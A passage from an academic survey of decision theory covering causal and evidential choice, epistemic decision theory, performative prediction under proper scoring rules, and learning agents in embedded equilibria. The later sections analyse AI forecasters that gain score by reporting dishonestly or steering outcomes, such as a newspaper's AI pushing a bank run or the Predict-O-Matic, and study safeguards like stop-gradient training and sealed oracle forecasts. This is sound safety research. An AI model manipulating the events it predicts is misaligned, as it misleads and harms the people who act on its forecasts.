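The causal expected utilities of the two boxes always add up to $100, because a, b and e add up to 1. At least one box is therefore worth $50 or more, so the $40 envelope never has the highest causal expected utility. The only deliberational equilibrium is an even split between the boxes, so Arntzenius's and Joyce's agents both end up opening a box, and it is almost always empty. Agents that take the envelope leave with $40. Every room contains $140, so the box-takers don't do worse because less money was available to them. They can't do better by tossing a coin, because the Frustrater detects and punishes randomising.

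A causal theorist can reply that anyone who takes the envelope gets $10 less than either box would have given them, since both boxes then hold $50. An undecided agent also thinks each box has an even chance of holding $100, so by its own estimate it is giving up $40 for something worth $50. Each step of this reply is correct, but the calculation leaves out the agent's knowledge that it will almost certainly open an empty box.

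Spencer and Wells explain the failure by arguing that causal expected utility can't always guide a choice. To choose an act in order to maximise causal expected utility, an agent must be able to know both that it will do the act and that the act has the highest value. They call this *stable access*. The agent in the Frustrater case can't have it. If it knows it will take box A, it knows box B is better, and if it knows it will take the envelope, it knows both boxes are better. They conclude that only agents with stable access to causal expected utility are required to maximise it.

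Their rule handles the Frustrater, but it does not change the result in the friendly predictor case. An agent that is 80% sure it will take A can know that A has the higher causal expected utility, and would still know this after deciding on A. It therefore has stable access, and the rule requires it to take A.

### Declining a free $1,000

In *Frustration and Delay*, Ahmed describes a case that makes the drawback of the causal calculation harder to dismiss. One of two boxes contains $1,000,000. The agent can take box A now, take box B now, or accept $1,000 and choose between the boxes in five minutes. A brain scan with reliability c has already detected which box the agent will eventually take, and the million is in the other one. Taking the $1,000 does not change the scan, the contents of the boxes, or which box the agent will eventually take.

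Everyone should apparently accept the $1,000. But the causal values of taking A now and taking B now add up to $1,000,000, so one of them is at least $500,000. If the agent delays, it will probably pick the empty box later, so delaying is worth:

U(delay) = 1,000 + (1 − c) × 1,000,000

When c is 0.99, that is $11,000. The agent turns down the $1,000 and takes a box now, although its chance of winning the million is 1% either way. It does this whenever c is above 0.501.

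One might object that taking the $1,000 wouldn't change the agent's opinion about where the million is. In five minutes it would favour the same box as now, and it would be $1,000 richer. Ahmed answers that the agent can't choose now what it will do then. A causal reasoner treats its present acts as under its control and its future acts as outcomes to predict, and it predicts that it will pick the wrong box. Joyce himself describes future choices this way.

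Ahmed earlier used a similar case in which the agent could pay a small sum to let a random device choose. Joyce replied that an evenly undecided agent already thinks each box has an even chance of containing the million, so buying randomness would be "paying for what you already take yourself to have". The new case uses this reasoning against Joyce, because by Joyce's standards the choice in five minutes will offer gambles just as good as the current ones, plus $1,000.

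In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow urges caution about arguments of this kind. He presents another decision in which causal reasoners seem exploitable and end up poor, and argues that they seem exploitable only because of a mistake about when one decision counts as part of a larger one. A causal theorist could try to defend refusing the money in a similar way, by saying that choosing a box now and choosing it later are different decisions. That seems a poor reason to refuse it, since the only practical effect of taking the money is to have $1,000 more.

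### What a state of indecision is worth

Equilibrium theories also need the balance point to be acceptable. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that Arntzenius values it wrongly. The mistake resembles one about betting. Suppose Tom and Tim are either both cats or both dogs, with even odds. A $100 bet on Tim's species is fair whichever way you bet. But if you must bet that Tim is a dog whenever Tom is a cat, and that Tim is a cat whenever Tom is a dog, you are certain to lose $100, even though the average value of the two fair bets is zero.

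Suppose a game-show host has put $100 in whichever of two boxes he predicted the contestant would leave shut, and anyone who opens box A gets an extra $10. At equilibrium the contestant is 55% likely to open A, and each box has a causal value of $55, so the average is also $55. But if the host foresees which box she will finally open, she never gets the $100. She gets $10 if she opens A and nothing if she opens B, so her state of indecision is worth $5.50. If she had decided on A, she could have expected $10.

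The problem is smaller if the mixture is only a belief, as with Schwarz's similar objection to Skyrms. But Arntzenius still needs a value for each mixture to rank one equilibrium against another. Plommer tentatively prefers Joyce's view, which reaches similar probabilities by requiring the agent to use its evidence, so it doesn't need the mixture to be a good choice.

Even if indecision is only a state of belief, an agent can be punished for it. In Schwarz's example, Death predicts with only 60% accuracy which of two cities a traveller will go to, while Death's sister kills anyone who ends deliberation unsure where to go. A traveller who makes a firm decision has a 40% chance of surviving, but one who reaches the equilibrium, which is a state of indecision, has none. Yet neither firm decision is stable, because deciding on one city makes the other look safer.

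Arntzenius could answer as he does in discussing Newcomb's problem. If a predictor enriched people who take only one box even when they can see money in both, taking one box would make them richer but would still be mad. Perhaps Death's sister likewise rewards people for being irrational. Schwarz wants more from a decision theory. He thinks it should provide instructions for building an ideal agent, and that these should cover cases where no act is stable. For those cases, he considers saying that every act is forbidden, that the theory has no verdict, or that a backup rule applies, but he doesn't settle on any of them.

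### Ranking options by how far they recommend themselves

Even when a stable act exists, it can be a bad one. Spencer and Wells use Skyrms's "Three Shells" against rules that always prefer ratifiable acts. In this case, a reliable predictor puts money under shells J, K and L before the agent chooses one. If it foresaw J, it put $1 under J and nothing under K or L. If it foresaw K, it put $9 under K and $10 under L, and if it foresaw L, it put $10 under K and $9 under L. Only J is ratifiable, so an agent following those rules takes $1 when it could have had $9. Arntzenius avoids this result because an even split between K and L is also an equilibrium, and a more valuable one. An agent that deliberates in Joyce's way also avoids it, unless it starts out more than about 90% sure it will choose J.

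David James Barnett proposed treating ratifiability as a matter of degree, under the name *graded ratifiability*, and Gallow has a similar proposal. Suppose the agent has decided on act a, and ask by how much a then beats the alternative b, or falls short of it:

margin(a) = U(a | a) − U(b | a)

With two options, the agent takes the one with the larger margin.

| Problem | Act supposed chosen | Its value | Value of the alternative | Margin |
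|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | Press | −89 | 0 | −89 |
| Button | Refrain | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| Newcomb, 90% accuracy | Opaque box alone | $900,000 | $901,000 | −$1,000 |
| Newcomb, 90% accuracy | Both boxes | $101,000 | $100,000 | +$1,000 |
| Friendly predictor | A | $100 | $0 | +$100 |
| Friendly predictor | B | $200 | $0 | +$200 |

The man refrains from pressing the button, as Egan thought he should. The agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and box B from the friendly predictor, whatever it first expected to do. Comparing margins in pairs also favours the Frustrater's envelope. An agent who takes the envelope gets $10 less than either box would have given it, while an agent who takes a box gets $40 less than the envelope would have given it.

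These verdicts are attractive, but the rule selects B because of B's margin over A when B is foreseen, not because B-takers end up richer. Change the example so that, when the predictor foresees B, it puts $150 in box A as well as $200 in B. Choosing B still leads to $200 and choosing A to $100, but B's margin is now only $50, so the agent takes A. Arntzenius's rule still selects B.

Gallow accepts results of this kind. He holds that a choice's instrumental value lies in how much better it makes things, and the predictor is responsible for the $150 in the unchosen box. He comments on a case by Schwarz in which a traveller chooses among three cities. Something mildly unpleasant, worth −1, awaits him in two of them, and torture, worth −20, awaits him in the third. If he decides on the third city, however, he expects poison gas, worth −25, in the other two. Going to the third city is the only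 ratifiable act, but Gallow recommends going to one of the other two. If the gas were worth −30, Gallow says, the traveller should choose the torture, because that would improve on the alternatives by 10, while choosing a mildly unpleasant city would improve on torture by only 9.

If there are two options and the predictor's accuracy for each is fixed, the difference between their causal values changes linearly with the probability of choosing one of them. The option with the larger margin is therefore always the one that looks better to an agent at exactly 50%. Ranking the options by margin thus amounts to having every agent calculate as if it were evenly undecided, so its actual starting belief doesn't affect the choice.

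### Is the starting belief evidence?

Whether that is an improvement depends on what the 80% in the friendly predictor example represents. Every decision theory allows a choice to depend on evidence about the boxes. If the 80% reflects the agent having taken A in eight of ten earlier rounds, the predictor has probably seen the same record, so A is probably full. An agent that takes A is then responding to its information, and it is no objection that someone with different information would take B.

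Critics can answer, as Gallow does, that a first expectation isn't always evidence. Even a well-founded one differs from ordinary evidence about what a box contains. If the agent saw a leaked copy of a prediction that it would take A, and then took B, it would find B empty. But if the agent only expected to take A and then took B, it would nearly always find $200, because the predictor was forecasting the act and would have foreseen the change of mind.

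This argument uses the act as evidence for what is already in the box, as people do when they take one box in Newcomb's problem, and a strict causal theorist will object to that. But Arntzenius and Gallow take both of Newcomb's boxes and still choose B here, so a causal theorist doesn't have to let the choice depend on the starting belief. The agent's record also depends on its theory. If it took A in eight of ten rounds because it follows a rule to take whichever box it expects to take, the rule helped produce the evidence that now favours A.

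## Can accuracy decide between beliefs that would each come true?

An agent that wants only to believe the truth could compare the beliefs open to it and adopt the most accurate, without using payoffs or a starting belief. With the friendly predictor, this rules out the balance at 2/3, because that belief leaves the agent unsure what it will do. But certainty of A and certainty of B would both be perfectly accurate, so the agent would need a finer standard of accuracy to choose between them.

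### Leap, and a bribe for believing a falsehood

Hilary Greaves gave the standard examples of this problem in *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013). In her Leap example, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and confidence helps him. His chance of clearing it equals his *credence*, or degree of belief, that he will, so every credence is self-consistent.

Suppose we measure inaccuracy by the squared difference between a credence and the truth, counting truth as 1 and falsehood as 0. Bob's expected inaccuracy is then x(1 − x), which is 0.25 when x is 0.5 and zero when he is certain either way. On this measure he should be certain, but being sure he will fall is as good as being sure he will land on the other side.

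Greaves considers several theories that treat accuracy as the only thing of value. The simplest assumes that an agent's beliefs have no effect on what is true, so it doesn't fit these cases. An evidential version values each credence by how accurate the agent should expect to be, given that it has that credence. In Leap, this version recommends credences of 0 and 1 equally. A causal version values each credence by the accuracy that adopting it would bring about. In a deliberational version, modelled on Arntzenius's theory, the agent recalculates until its credences stop changing. This version permits every credence in Leap. If Bob's credence is 0.3, he thinks he has a 30% chance, and by that estimate no other credence would be more accurate.

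The evidential and causal versions can give different answers when somebody has predicted the belief. In Greaves's Embezzlement case, Charlie has conclusive evidence that a colleague stole money. The colleague predicts beliefs well. The more strongly he expected Charlie to think him guilty, the more likely he is to have set up a coin toss that may have reversed every statement in some files Charlie has read. Believing him innocent would be evidence that the files are sound, so the evidential version can favour that belief. On the causal version the belief gains nothing, because it can't change whether the colleague has already tampered with the files.

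The causal version does no better than the evidential one when the belief itself changes the facts. In Imps, Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each will come out with probability 1 − 0.5x, where x is her credence that the first child is there. If she is certain that the first child is there, each of the ten has a 0.5 chance of coming out, and her expected inaccuracy over all eleven children is 2.5. If she convinces herself that the first child is not there, all ten will come out, and she can be certain of that in advance. Her total inaccuracy is then 1, all of it from her false belief about the first child. On this measure, denying what she sees is more accurate overall whenever the summerhouse holds more than four children.

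Greaves found no version of epistemic decision theory that sensibly handled every case where the truth of a belief depends on whether the agent holds it. She took this as a sign that rational belief is not simply a matter of choosing the beliefs that would be most accurate.

### Judging the belief or judging its adoption

Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, answer that Greaves conflates evaluating the act of coming to have a credence with evaluating the credence itself. The act, like any other, is good to the extent that it brings about what the agent wants, while the credence is good to the extent that it fits the world as it is. They compare beliefs to a detective's notes in an example from Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while the detective writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and he puts margarine in his basket, the mistake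 is in what he did. If the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in her notes, and she couldn't correct it by swapping the contents of the basket.

If Emily wants only accuracy, taking the bribe is her best act. But whatever credence she has, she knows there is a child in front of her, so she should regard a state with full credence in this as more accurate than any state without it. Once she has taken the bribe, she can see that her credences are less accurate than a set with full credence that all eleven children are outside, even though adopting that set would send some of the ten back indoors. She would judge her own credences the most accurate only if they were the honest ones, and Konek and Levinstein hold that rational belief depends on evaluating states rather than acts.

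This needs an extra principle, because if Emily gave the visible child credence 0, she would rate herself as perfectly accurate by her own credences. Konek and Levinstein therefore have her estimate accuracy from the chances she knows instead of from her credences. They concede that one could construct a case in which the bribe is for being wrong about the chances themselves, and they don't claim that the principle is fully general.

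Their reply deals with bribes but does not narrow the choice in Leap. When credences are judged as states, each of Bob's scores highest by its own estimate, including the one that makes him certain to fall. Returning to counterfactual results doesn't help either. The *Counterfactualism Handout* defends a norm that evaluates a belief by what would be true if one had it, rather than by what is in fact true, and answers the charge that this licenses bribes. But Bob's two certainties would each be true if he had them, so this norm cannot choose between them. If he should believe he will make it, that is because he wants to live, and FixDT uses preferences of that kind to choose.

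### Paying a forecaster for accuracy

Konek and Levinstein's distinction gives less protection against a forecaster that chooses what to report, since a report is an act. A proper scoring rule pays for forecasts in a way that makes reporting one's true probability the best policy, provided the report doesn't affect the outcome. The quadratic score, which charges a forecaster the squared difference used above to measure Bob's inaccuracy, is an example. If the true chance is q, the expected charge for reporting p is:

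(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the penalty for misreporting. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and an ordinary forecaster can't change it, so the best report is p = q. But if the report changes q, a forecaster can also lower the total by making the event more predictable, as the performatively optimal model of the marked coin did.

Suppose that reporting p makes the true chance 0.05 + 0.9p. The only self-consistent report is 0.5.

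| Report | True chance that results | Penalty for misreporting | Unpredictability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.275 | 0.0006 | 0.1994 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.725 | 0.0006 | 0.1994 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.05 |

The total expected penalty is 0.05 + 0.8p(1 − p), where p is the report. It is highest at 0.5, so the honest report is the worst one available. Reporting 0 instead makes the forecast wrong by five percentage points, which adds 0.0025 to the penalty, but it also lowers the event's probability from 50% to 5%, which reduces the penalty by 0.2025.

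Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that the best-scoring report is normally not self-consistent. A scoring rule is strictly proper if the true probability is the only best report when reports have no influence. For any such rule and any fixed point other than complete certainty, they construct a response map on which that point is the only self-consistent report but another report scores better. This can hold even when the map dampens the forecast's influence.

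For the quadratic score with two outcomes, the reason is short. Write R for the response map. At a best report strictly between 0 and 1, the expected loss must be momentarily flat, which requires:

p − R(p) = (slope of R at p) × (p − 1/2)

If p is self-consistent, the left side is zero, so either the slope is zero, meaning that small changes in the report have no effect, or p is exactly 1/2. Even then the report may be the worst one, as in the table. Other smooth scoring rules have similar conditions, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a response map drawn at random from a suitably smooth family has zero probability of satisfying such a condition. Reports of 0 and 1 are exempt, because a forecaster at the end of the scale can't exaggerate any further. The friendly predictor's two certainties are therefore exempt, so each is both self-consistent and score-maximising.

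### How far the best report is from an honest one

The same equation limits the error in a best report to at most the slope times the report's distance from 1/2, so with two outcomes the error is never more than half the slope. Suppose the slope is 0.2 and the self-consistent report is 70%. The best report is then about 77%, which makes the true chance about 71%. Oesterheld and colleagues also bound how far the best report can be from the self-consistent one when the slope is below 1. In this example their bound is 6.7 percentage points, which is exactly the distance between the two reports.

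In their simulations, errors reach the worst-case limits for slopes up to 0.5. The logarithmic score, the usual basis for training language models, has a worst-case error less than half the quadratic score's. With five outcomes and 948 randomly generated response maps, the average straight-line distance between the best report under the quadratic score and the probabilities it produced was 0.10. In a quarter of cases, the distance was more than 0.138. These maps are simplified, so the figures show only that sizeable errors don't require a contrived example.

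With two outcomes, a principal who knows how strongly the world can respond can find a rule that keeps errors within any tolerance, but the rule is hardly usable. Oesterheld and colleagues propose one whose stakes grow exponentially with the reported probability. For a rule of this form to keep errors within one percentage point for slopes up to 1, the penalty for a small misreport has to be about 17 million times as large when the true chance is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. They prove that the stakes of every rule with such a guarantee vary in much the same way. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small, and when the world's response is weak, the smallest error that any rule can guarantee shrinks only in proportion to that response.

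### Extreme forecasts score best

If a forecaster can give only self-consistent reports, the misreporting penalty is zero and the quadratic loss is p(1 − p), so the best report is whichever one is farthest from 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under any strictly proper scoring rule, a self-consistent report lying between others scores worse than at least one of them. This is because the expected score of an honest forecast is a convex function of the forecast, so it is highest at either the lowest or the highest self-consistent report.

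In their example, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their savings. The response map is:

R(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run would each come true. Their expected quadratic losses are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so the middle forecast does worse and the other two tie, even though the bank will probably survive under one and probably fail under the other. If reports don't have to be self-consistent, the score favors the worse outcome. The best report is then that a run is certain, which makes the chance of a run 94.6% and has an expected loss of 0.054. The best low report, about 3%, has an expected loss of 0.078.

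The newspaper could change this by adding a bonus of 0.05 whenever there is no run. The bonus doesn't depend on the forecast, so the rule is still strictly proper, and a forecaster without influence would report as before. But a forecaster who can influence whether there is a run now does best by reporting a low probability of one. A bonus for a run would favor a high probability instead. These rules all reward accuracy equally well in the sense that proper scoring was designed to capture, but they favor different outcomes for the bank. Choosing between them therefore requires a preference about whether the bank fails.

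The same thing happens when a forecast guides a decision. Suppose a manager will pick whichever of two projects has the better forecast, and will pay the forecaster by the quadratic score on the chosen project. Project X has a 60% chance of success and project Y has 10%. If the forecaster reports honestly, the manager chooses X and the forecaster's expected loss is 0.24. If it reports 0% for X and 10% for Y, the manager chooses Y and the expected loss is only 0.09. Nobody tests the false forecast about X, just as nobody tests an off-path belief. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm identified this kind of incentive in 2010. Oesterheld and colleagues describe later work that offers remedies, including having the manager choose partly at random and aligning the scoring rule with the manager's goals. The second remedy again relies on payoffs.

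### Audits and fixed fees

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds the threat of an audit. The further a report is from the event's original probability, the more likely an audit is to catch it and lead to a fine. In the example with a 70% fixed point and a slope of 0.2, an expected fine equal to the square of that distance lowers the best report from 76.7% to 72.5%. A fine ten times as large lowers it to 70.4%. No finite fine of this type lowers it to 70%, because the gain from a tiny exaggeration is proportional to its size, while the expected fine is proportional to its square. Chan proves this for every strictly proper rule, unless the original probability is 0, 1/2 or 1.

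Chan's solution is to pay the forecaster a fixed fee, so the audit is the only incentive. This resembles a salary, but Chan admits it is unclear how to fine an algorithm. The audit also requires some knowledge of the probability that the forecast was supposed to supply.

Another difficulty is that Chan counts a report as honest if it matches the probability *before* anyone hears it. In one of Chan's models, a confident forecast makes the event less predictable, as when supporters of a candidate who seems sure to win stay at home. If her chance was originally 90%, reporting 90% reduces it to about 64%, while a report of about 78% would match her chance after voters heard it. The fixed fee with audits rewards reporting 90%, so it removes the motive to manipulate the vote but doesn't produce a forecast that voters could rely on.

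### Training that ignores the forecast's effect

A forecaster doesn't have to choose its reports for their total effect on its score. Oesterheld and colleagues compare two methods that improve a forecast in small steps, each in the direction that raises the expected score. The first accounts for how changing the forecast changes the outcome. The second treats the current outcome probabilities as fixed while it calculates the direction, then updates them before the next step. Programmers call this a *stop-gradient* because it blocks the forecast's effect on those probabilities from entering the calculation.

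In the example where reporting p makes the chance 0.05 + 0.9p, suppose the forecast starts at 0.6. The true chance is then 0.59. With the stop-gradient, the forecast moves down towards 0.59, which lowers the chance too, and this continues until the forecast reaches the honest report of 0.5. Without the stop-gradient, each step moves the forecast further from 0.5, because a more extreme report makes the event more predictable, and the forecast ends at 1.

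Ordinary supervised training works like the stop-gradient. It compares each forecast with the outcome and adjusts the forecast as if it had no effect on that outcome. Reinforcement learning that uses the score as its reward does account for this effect, because it strengthens forecasts that score well, regardless of why they do.

Oesterheld and colleagues use an "oracle game" to describe the stop-gradient's target. One player chooses the forecast p to predict q, and the other chooses q to match R(p), the probabilities that the forecast produces. Each gets a proper score and takes the other's choice as given. The Nash equilibria are the self-consistent forecasts. If the player choosing p instead moves first and anticipates the reply, the result is the score-maximising report. Stable and optimal models in general differ in the same way. Greaves's deliberational theory selects the equilibria,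 and her evidential theory selects the maximum.

Retraining that converges ends in self-consistent forecasts. So does learning in which average regret goes to zero, if regret means how much better the learner could have done on the outcomes that actually occurred. A prediction market comes close to self-consistent forecasts when each trader is too small to move the price much, because such a trader has little to gain by influencing the event.

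None of this selects among fixed points on their merits. For the bank, the slope of R is 0.4 at the 10% forecast, 1.225 at 60% and 0.64 at 90%, so the outer two attract and the middle one repels. With repeated retraining, a model that starts out forecasting a 55% chance of a run ends at 10%, and one that starts at 65% ends at 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues consider it an advantage of such training that no goal guides the choice. That is a real advantage over a forecaster that actively seeks out whichever future is easiest to predict, but it doesn't protect depositors at the bank whose model starts at 65%. The proposal is most convincing where, as they suggest, people use the model only for questions with a single, desirable fixed point, which requires someone to work out the fixed points before asking.

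### The Predict-O-Matic and forecasts nobody reads

Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, which appeared on LessWrong in October 2019, is about a company that builds a machine to predict whatever people ask about. The machine's only task is to be accurate. The worry in the story is that this task alone may lead the machine to steer events, since people act on its predictions. Readers compared this to an assassination market, where someone who has bet on a death can profit by causing it.

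According to the results on scoring rules, a machine has an incentive to manipulate people if training rewards its final score, including the part it earned by making the world predictable. Training that treats outcomes as fixed removes this incentive, but the machine can still make a prediction that comes true only because people believed it.

This can happen even if the machine doesn't know that it exists. It might only have learned that a source it can't explain is always right. If it then writes a draft in that source's name forecasting a crash, the draft is evidence to the machine that there will be a crash, and its next draft will be more confident.

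Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke had already proposed a way to keep forecasts from influencing the outcomes they are scored on, in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017). Before each forecast, a random draw determines whether it will be sealed. Nobody reads a sealed forecast until the outcome is known, and the machine is then rewarded according to its score. If people read the forecast before then, the machine receives no reward, however accurate the forecast was. The machine can therefore earn a reward only when its forecast had no influence, and in those cases a proper scoring rule works as intended. Since the machine can't predict which forecasts will be sealed, it has an incentive to answer every question as if nobody would see the answer.

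Suppose the chance of a run on the bank is 20% when no forecast appears. The machine then reports 20%, whichever of the three fixed points it might otherwise have reached. The selection problem disappears, but only because the machine now predicts what would happen if no forecast were published. When the newspaper prints the 20% forecast, readers are slightly reassured and the chance of a run falls to about 16%, so the printed figure is wrong. The error is small and harmless here, but if forecasts usually have a large effect, a prediction about a world without the forecast may be of little use to the people reading it.

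Sealing also has to be frequent enough for the machine to learn from it, and the owners can't use the sealed forecasts they paid for. It must also remove all of the forecast's influence. If a rival newspaper prints a similar machine's forecast on the same day, depositors will respond to that one, and the sealed forecast will again be scored on an outcome that a very similar forecast has influenced.

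## Which equilibria can a learning agent reach?

An agent that meets the friendly predictor once can only reason about the boxes. If it meets the predictor every day, it can also learn from what it finds in them, but this experience may never lead it to B. An agent that starts out taking A finds $100 there every day, as it expected, and never discovers what it would have earned by taking B.

### Beliefs that experience never contradicts

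In the 1990s, the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer described this kind of situation as a *subjective equilibrium*. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) restates the definition for learning agents. Each agent has a policy, which is a rule for what to do after any history of events, and a model of its surroundings. The agents are in subjective equilibrium if each agent's policy is the best one according to its model, and its model correctly predicts everything it will see while they all follow these policies. Off-path beliefs, which are about what would happen if the agents acted differently, can be false because the agents never test them.

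Kalai and Lehrer proved that in a repeated game where players know their own payoffs and see every act, whatever happens in a subjective equilibrium also happens in some Nash equilibrium, so wrong beliefs about untried acts add no new kinds of play. If Ann never tries a different act because she wrongly thinks Bob would retaliate, her policy is also a best reply to a Bob who really would. Since she never provokes him, play would look the same with either Bob.

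If agents must also learn what rewards their actions bring, false beliefs can sustain almost any behaviour. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, in any environment, every set of deterministic policies is a subjective equilibrium for some set of beliefs. The policies are in equilibrium if, for example, each agent believes that deviating from its own policy would lead to disaster.

Suppose an agent facing the friendly predictor gives weight w to the false hypothesis that B is always empty and the remaining weight to the true hypothesis. Both hypotheses predict $100 in A for an agent that takes A, so w doesn't change as long as the agent takes A. An agent that cares only about today's money takes A if w is above 1/2. A patient agent has a reason to try B once, because if it finds $200 there, it can take B every day afterwards. If it values each day's money at 90% of the previous day's, it tries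 B when w is below 0.91. But if the false hypothesis is instead that opening B costs $10,000, the same agent takes A forever when w is above 0.09.

Exploring only when the expected benefit outweighs the expected loss is therefore not always enough. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) makes the same point about Bayesian agents in general, which may never learn to act well even if the truth is among their hypotheses. It proves a better result for *Thompson sampling*, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current weight, and acts for a while as if it were true. An agent that is 91% sure B is empty would act on the true hypothesis about one time in eleven. The predictor would foresee this, so the agent would find $200 and drop the false hypothesis.

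The theorem is weaker than this example suggests. If all the agents use Thompson sampling, they converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, but taking A and taking B are both Nash equilibria of the game between agent and predictor, so the theorem doesn't determine which one the agent reaches.

### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues model an agent that forms beliefs about *universes*, each of which combines a policy for the agent with an environment. The agent therefore predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and it updates its beliefs on both. Most theories of learning instead keep the agent's policy separate from the world it is learning about.

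For each possible act, the agent works out how its weights on the universes would change if it learned that it was doing that act, and what reward it should then expect. It takes the act with the highest expected reward. This is evidential reasoning, except that the agent learns the conditional probabilities from experience.

Acts are informative about the environment only if the agent's beliefs are *coupled*, meaning that its beliefs about its own policy and about the environment are not independent. Other agents might, for example, run the same program or have learned the same solution to a common problem. Meulemans and colleagues measure the *functional similarity* of policy π and environment ν by comparing the weight of the pair with the weight it would have if the two were independent:

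S = log( w(π, ν) / (w(π) × w(ν)) )

Suppose an agent thinks it is equally likely to be a cooperator or a defector. It assigns probability 0.6 to the other player being its copy and 0.4 to the other player being an independent draw from the same two types. The joint probability of two cooperators is then 0.4, compared with 0.25 under independence. Their similarity is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of these two numbers, which is 0.68 bits. A cooperator facing a defector has a joint probability of 0.1 and a similarity of −1.32 bits. The average similarity over all four pairs, weighted by their joint probabilities, is 0.28 bits. This average is the *mutual information* between policy and environment. If it is zero, the agent behaves exactly like one that treats itself as separate from the world.

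### Playing against a copy

Coupled beliefs make the most difference in the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, in which an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let x be the probability that the twin cooperates given that the agent does, and y the probability that the twin cooperates given that the agent defects:

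V(cooperate) = 2x

V(defect) = 3y + 1 × (1 − y) = 1 + 2y

Cooperation is better if x − y is more than 1/2. A causal reasoner would use the same probability in both lines, so it would always defect.

Meulemans and colleagues then let the twins play repeatedly without telling them that they are twins. Each agent cares only about the current round and starts with weight α on the hypothesis that the other is a copy. The remaining weight is on the hypothesis that the other's policy is drawn independently from a long list. The gap x − y equals the agent's current probability that the other is a copy, so the agent cooperates once this probability passes 1/2.

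If α is below 1/2, both agents defect in the first round. But each sees the other do the same, which is evidence that they are copies. For example, suppose a tenth of the policies on the list would defect forever against a defector, and half of the remaining ones switch to cooperation after each round. The table shows the probability that the other player is a copy.

| Rounds of mutual defection so far | If α is 20% | If α is 5% |
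|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5% |
| 1 | 31% | 9% |
| 2 | 43% | 14% |
| 3 | 54% | 20% |

Agents that start at 20% cooperate from the fourth round on, but agents that start at 5% never do, because their probability levels off at 34%. By then the only other hypothesis left is that the other player is an independent agent who always defects, and both hypotheses predict the same thing while the agents defect. With these numbers, agents eventually cooperate if α is above 1/11 and defect permanently if it is below.

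The twins that keep defecting predict every round correctly, but they are wrong about what would happen if they cooperated. Each thinks the other would probably defect, when in fact the other is running the same calculation and would have cooperated too. Each therefore gets 1 per round instead of 2. Random experiments would not correct this mistake. If each twin occasionally cooperated at random, independently of the other, it would usually find the other defecting, because the two would seldom experiment in the same round.

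Meulemans and colleagues argue that α should be large, since a universe with two identical agents has a description about half as long as one with two different agents of similar complexity. They also prove that a standard prior favouring simple universes always couples policy and environment, and that some pairs have arbitrarily high functional similarity. This work supports giving some weight to copies, but it doesn't show that α will pass the threshold in a particular game. "Always defect" is a very simple policy, so a preference for simplicity also raises the threshold.

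An ordinary learner that doesn't think of itself as part of the world can still end up cooperating. If it also has to learn how its environment works, it can hold the hypothesis that the environment copies its actions. The same threshold applies, and above it the learner settles on cooperation. The learner is wrong about the mechanism, because its cooperation doesn't cause its twin's, but nothing it observes reveals the error.

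### Subjective and embedded equilibria

In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent does what is best according to its own coupled beliefs, and those beliefs match everything that actually happens. Examples include mutual cooperation between the twins and permanent defection by agents with a low α.

Meulemans and colleagues also define a stricter *embedded equilibrium*, in which all agents know a distribution q over the ways their policies might be related, rather than each holding its own off-path beliefs. Kinship might determine q, or a designer might do so by making an AI play against itself. An agent evaluates an act it never takes by using q to predict the others' behavior conditional on that act. If q gives nearly all its weight to matching acts, a cooperating twin expects a payoff of 1 from defection and keeps cooperating. A defecting twin expects 2 from cooperation, so mutual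 defection is not an equilibrium under this q.

The same definition can settle the friendly predictor case if we treat the forecast as another player's act. If q correlates the forecast with the choice, an agent that takes A expects $200 from B, so taking B is the only embedded equilibrium. If q treats them as independent, an agent that takes A expects B to be empty, so taking A is an equilibrium too. Causal and evidential reasoners disagree about whether to treat the forecast as independent of the choice, so either version of q favors one of them.

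The main theorem concerns games that repeat forever and where everyone sees every act. It requires each agent to give positive weight to the true universe and positive probability to every act after every history. Then, with probability arbitrarily close to 1, the agents come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium in finite time. If they all have the same beliefs, their play also approaches that of an embedded equilibrium. Lasting defection can be such an equilibrium, since every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium for some q.

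A Bayesian agent converges because its total prediction error is limited. If it gives the true universe a prior weight of 1/1000, its total expected prediction loss over all time is at most log₂(1000), or about 10 bits, so its errors must eventually approach zero. This holds only for predictions about what the agent actually sees. The theorem guarantees that the agent will reach some self-consistent state, but that state may not be good.

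It is easy to ensure that every act has positive probability, for example by including among the agent's hypotheses a universe where everything happens at random. But the agent may then explain an act it hardly ever takes by supposing that it lives in that universe. The agent that would take the better path only if a cosmic ray had damaged it has the same problem.

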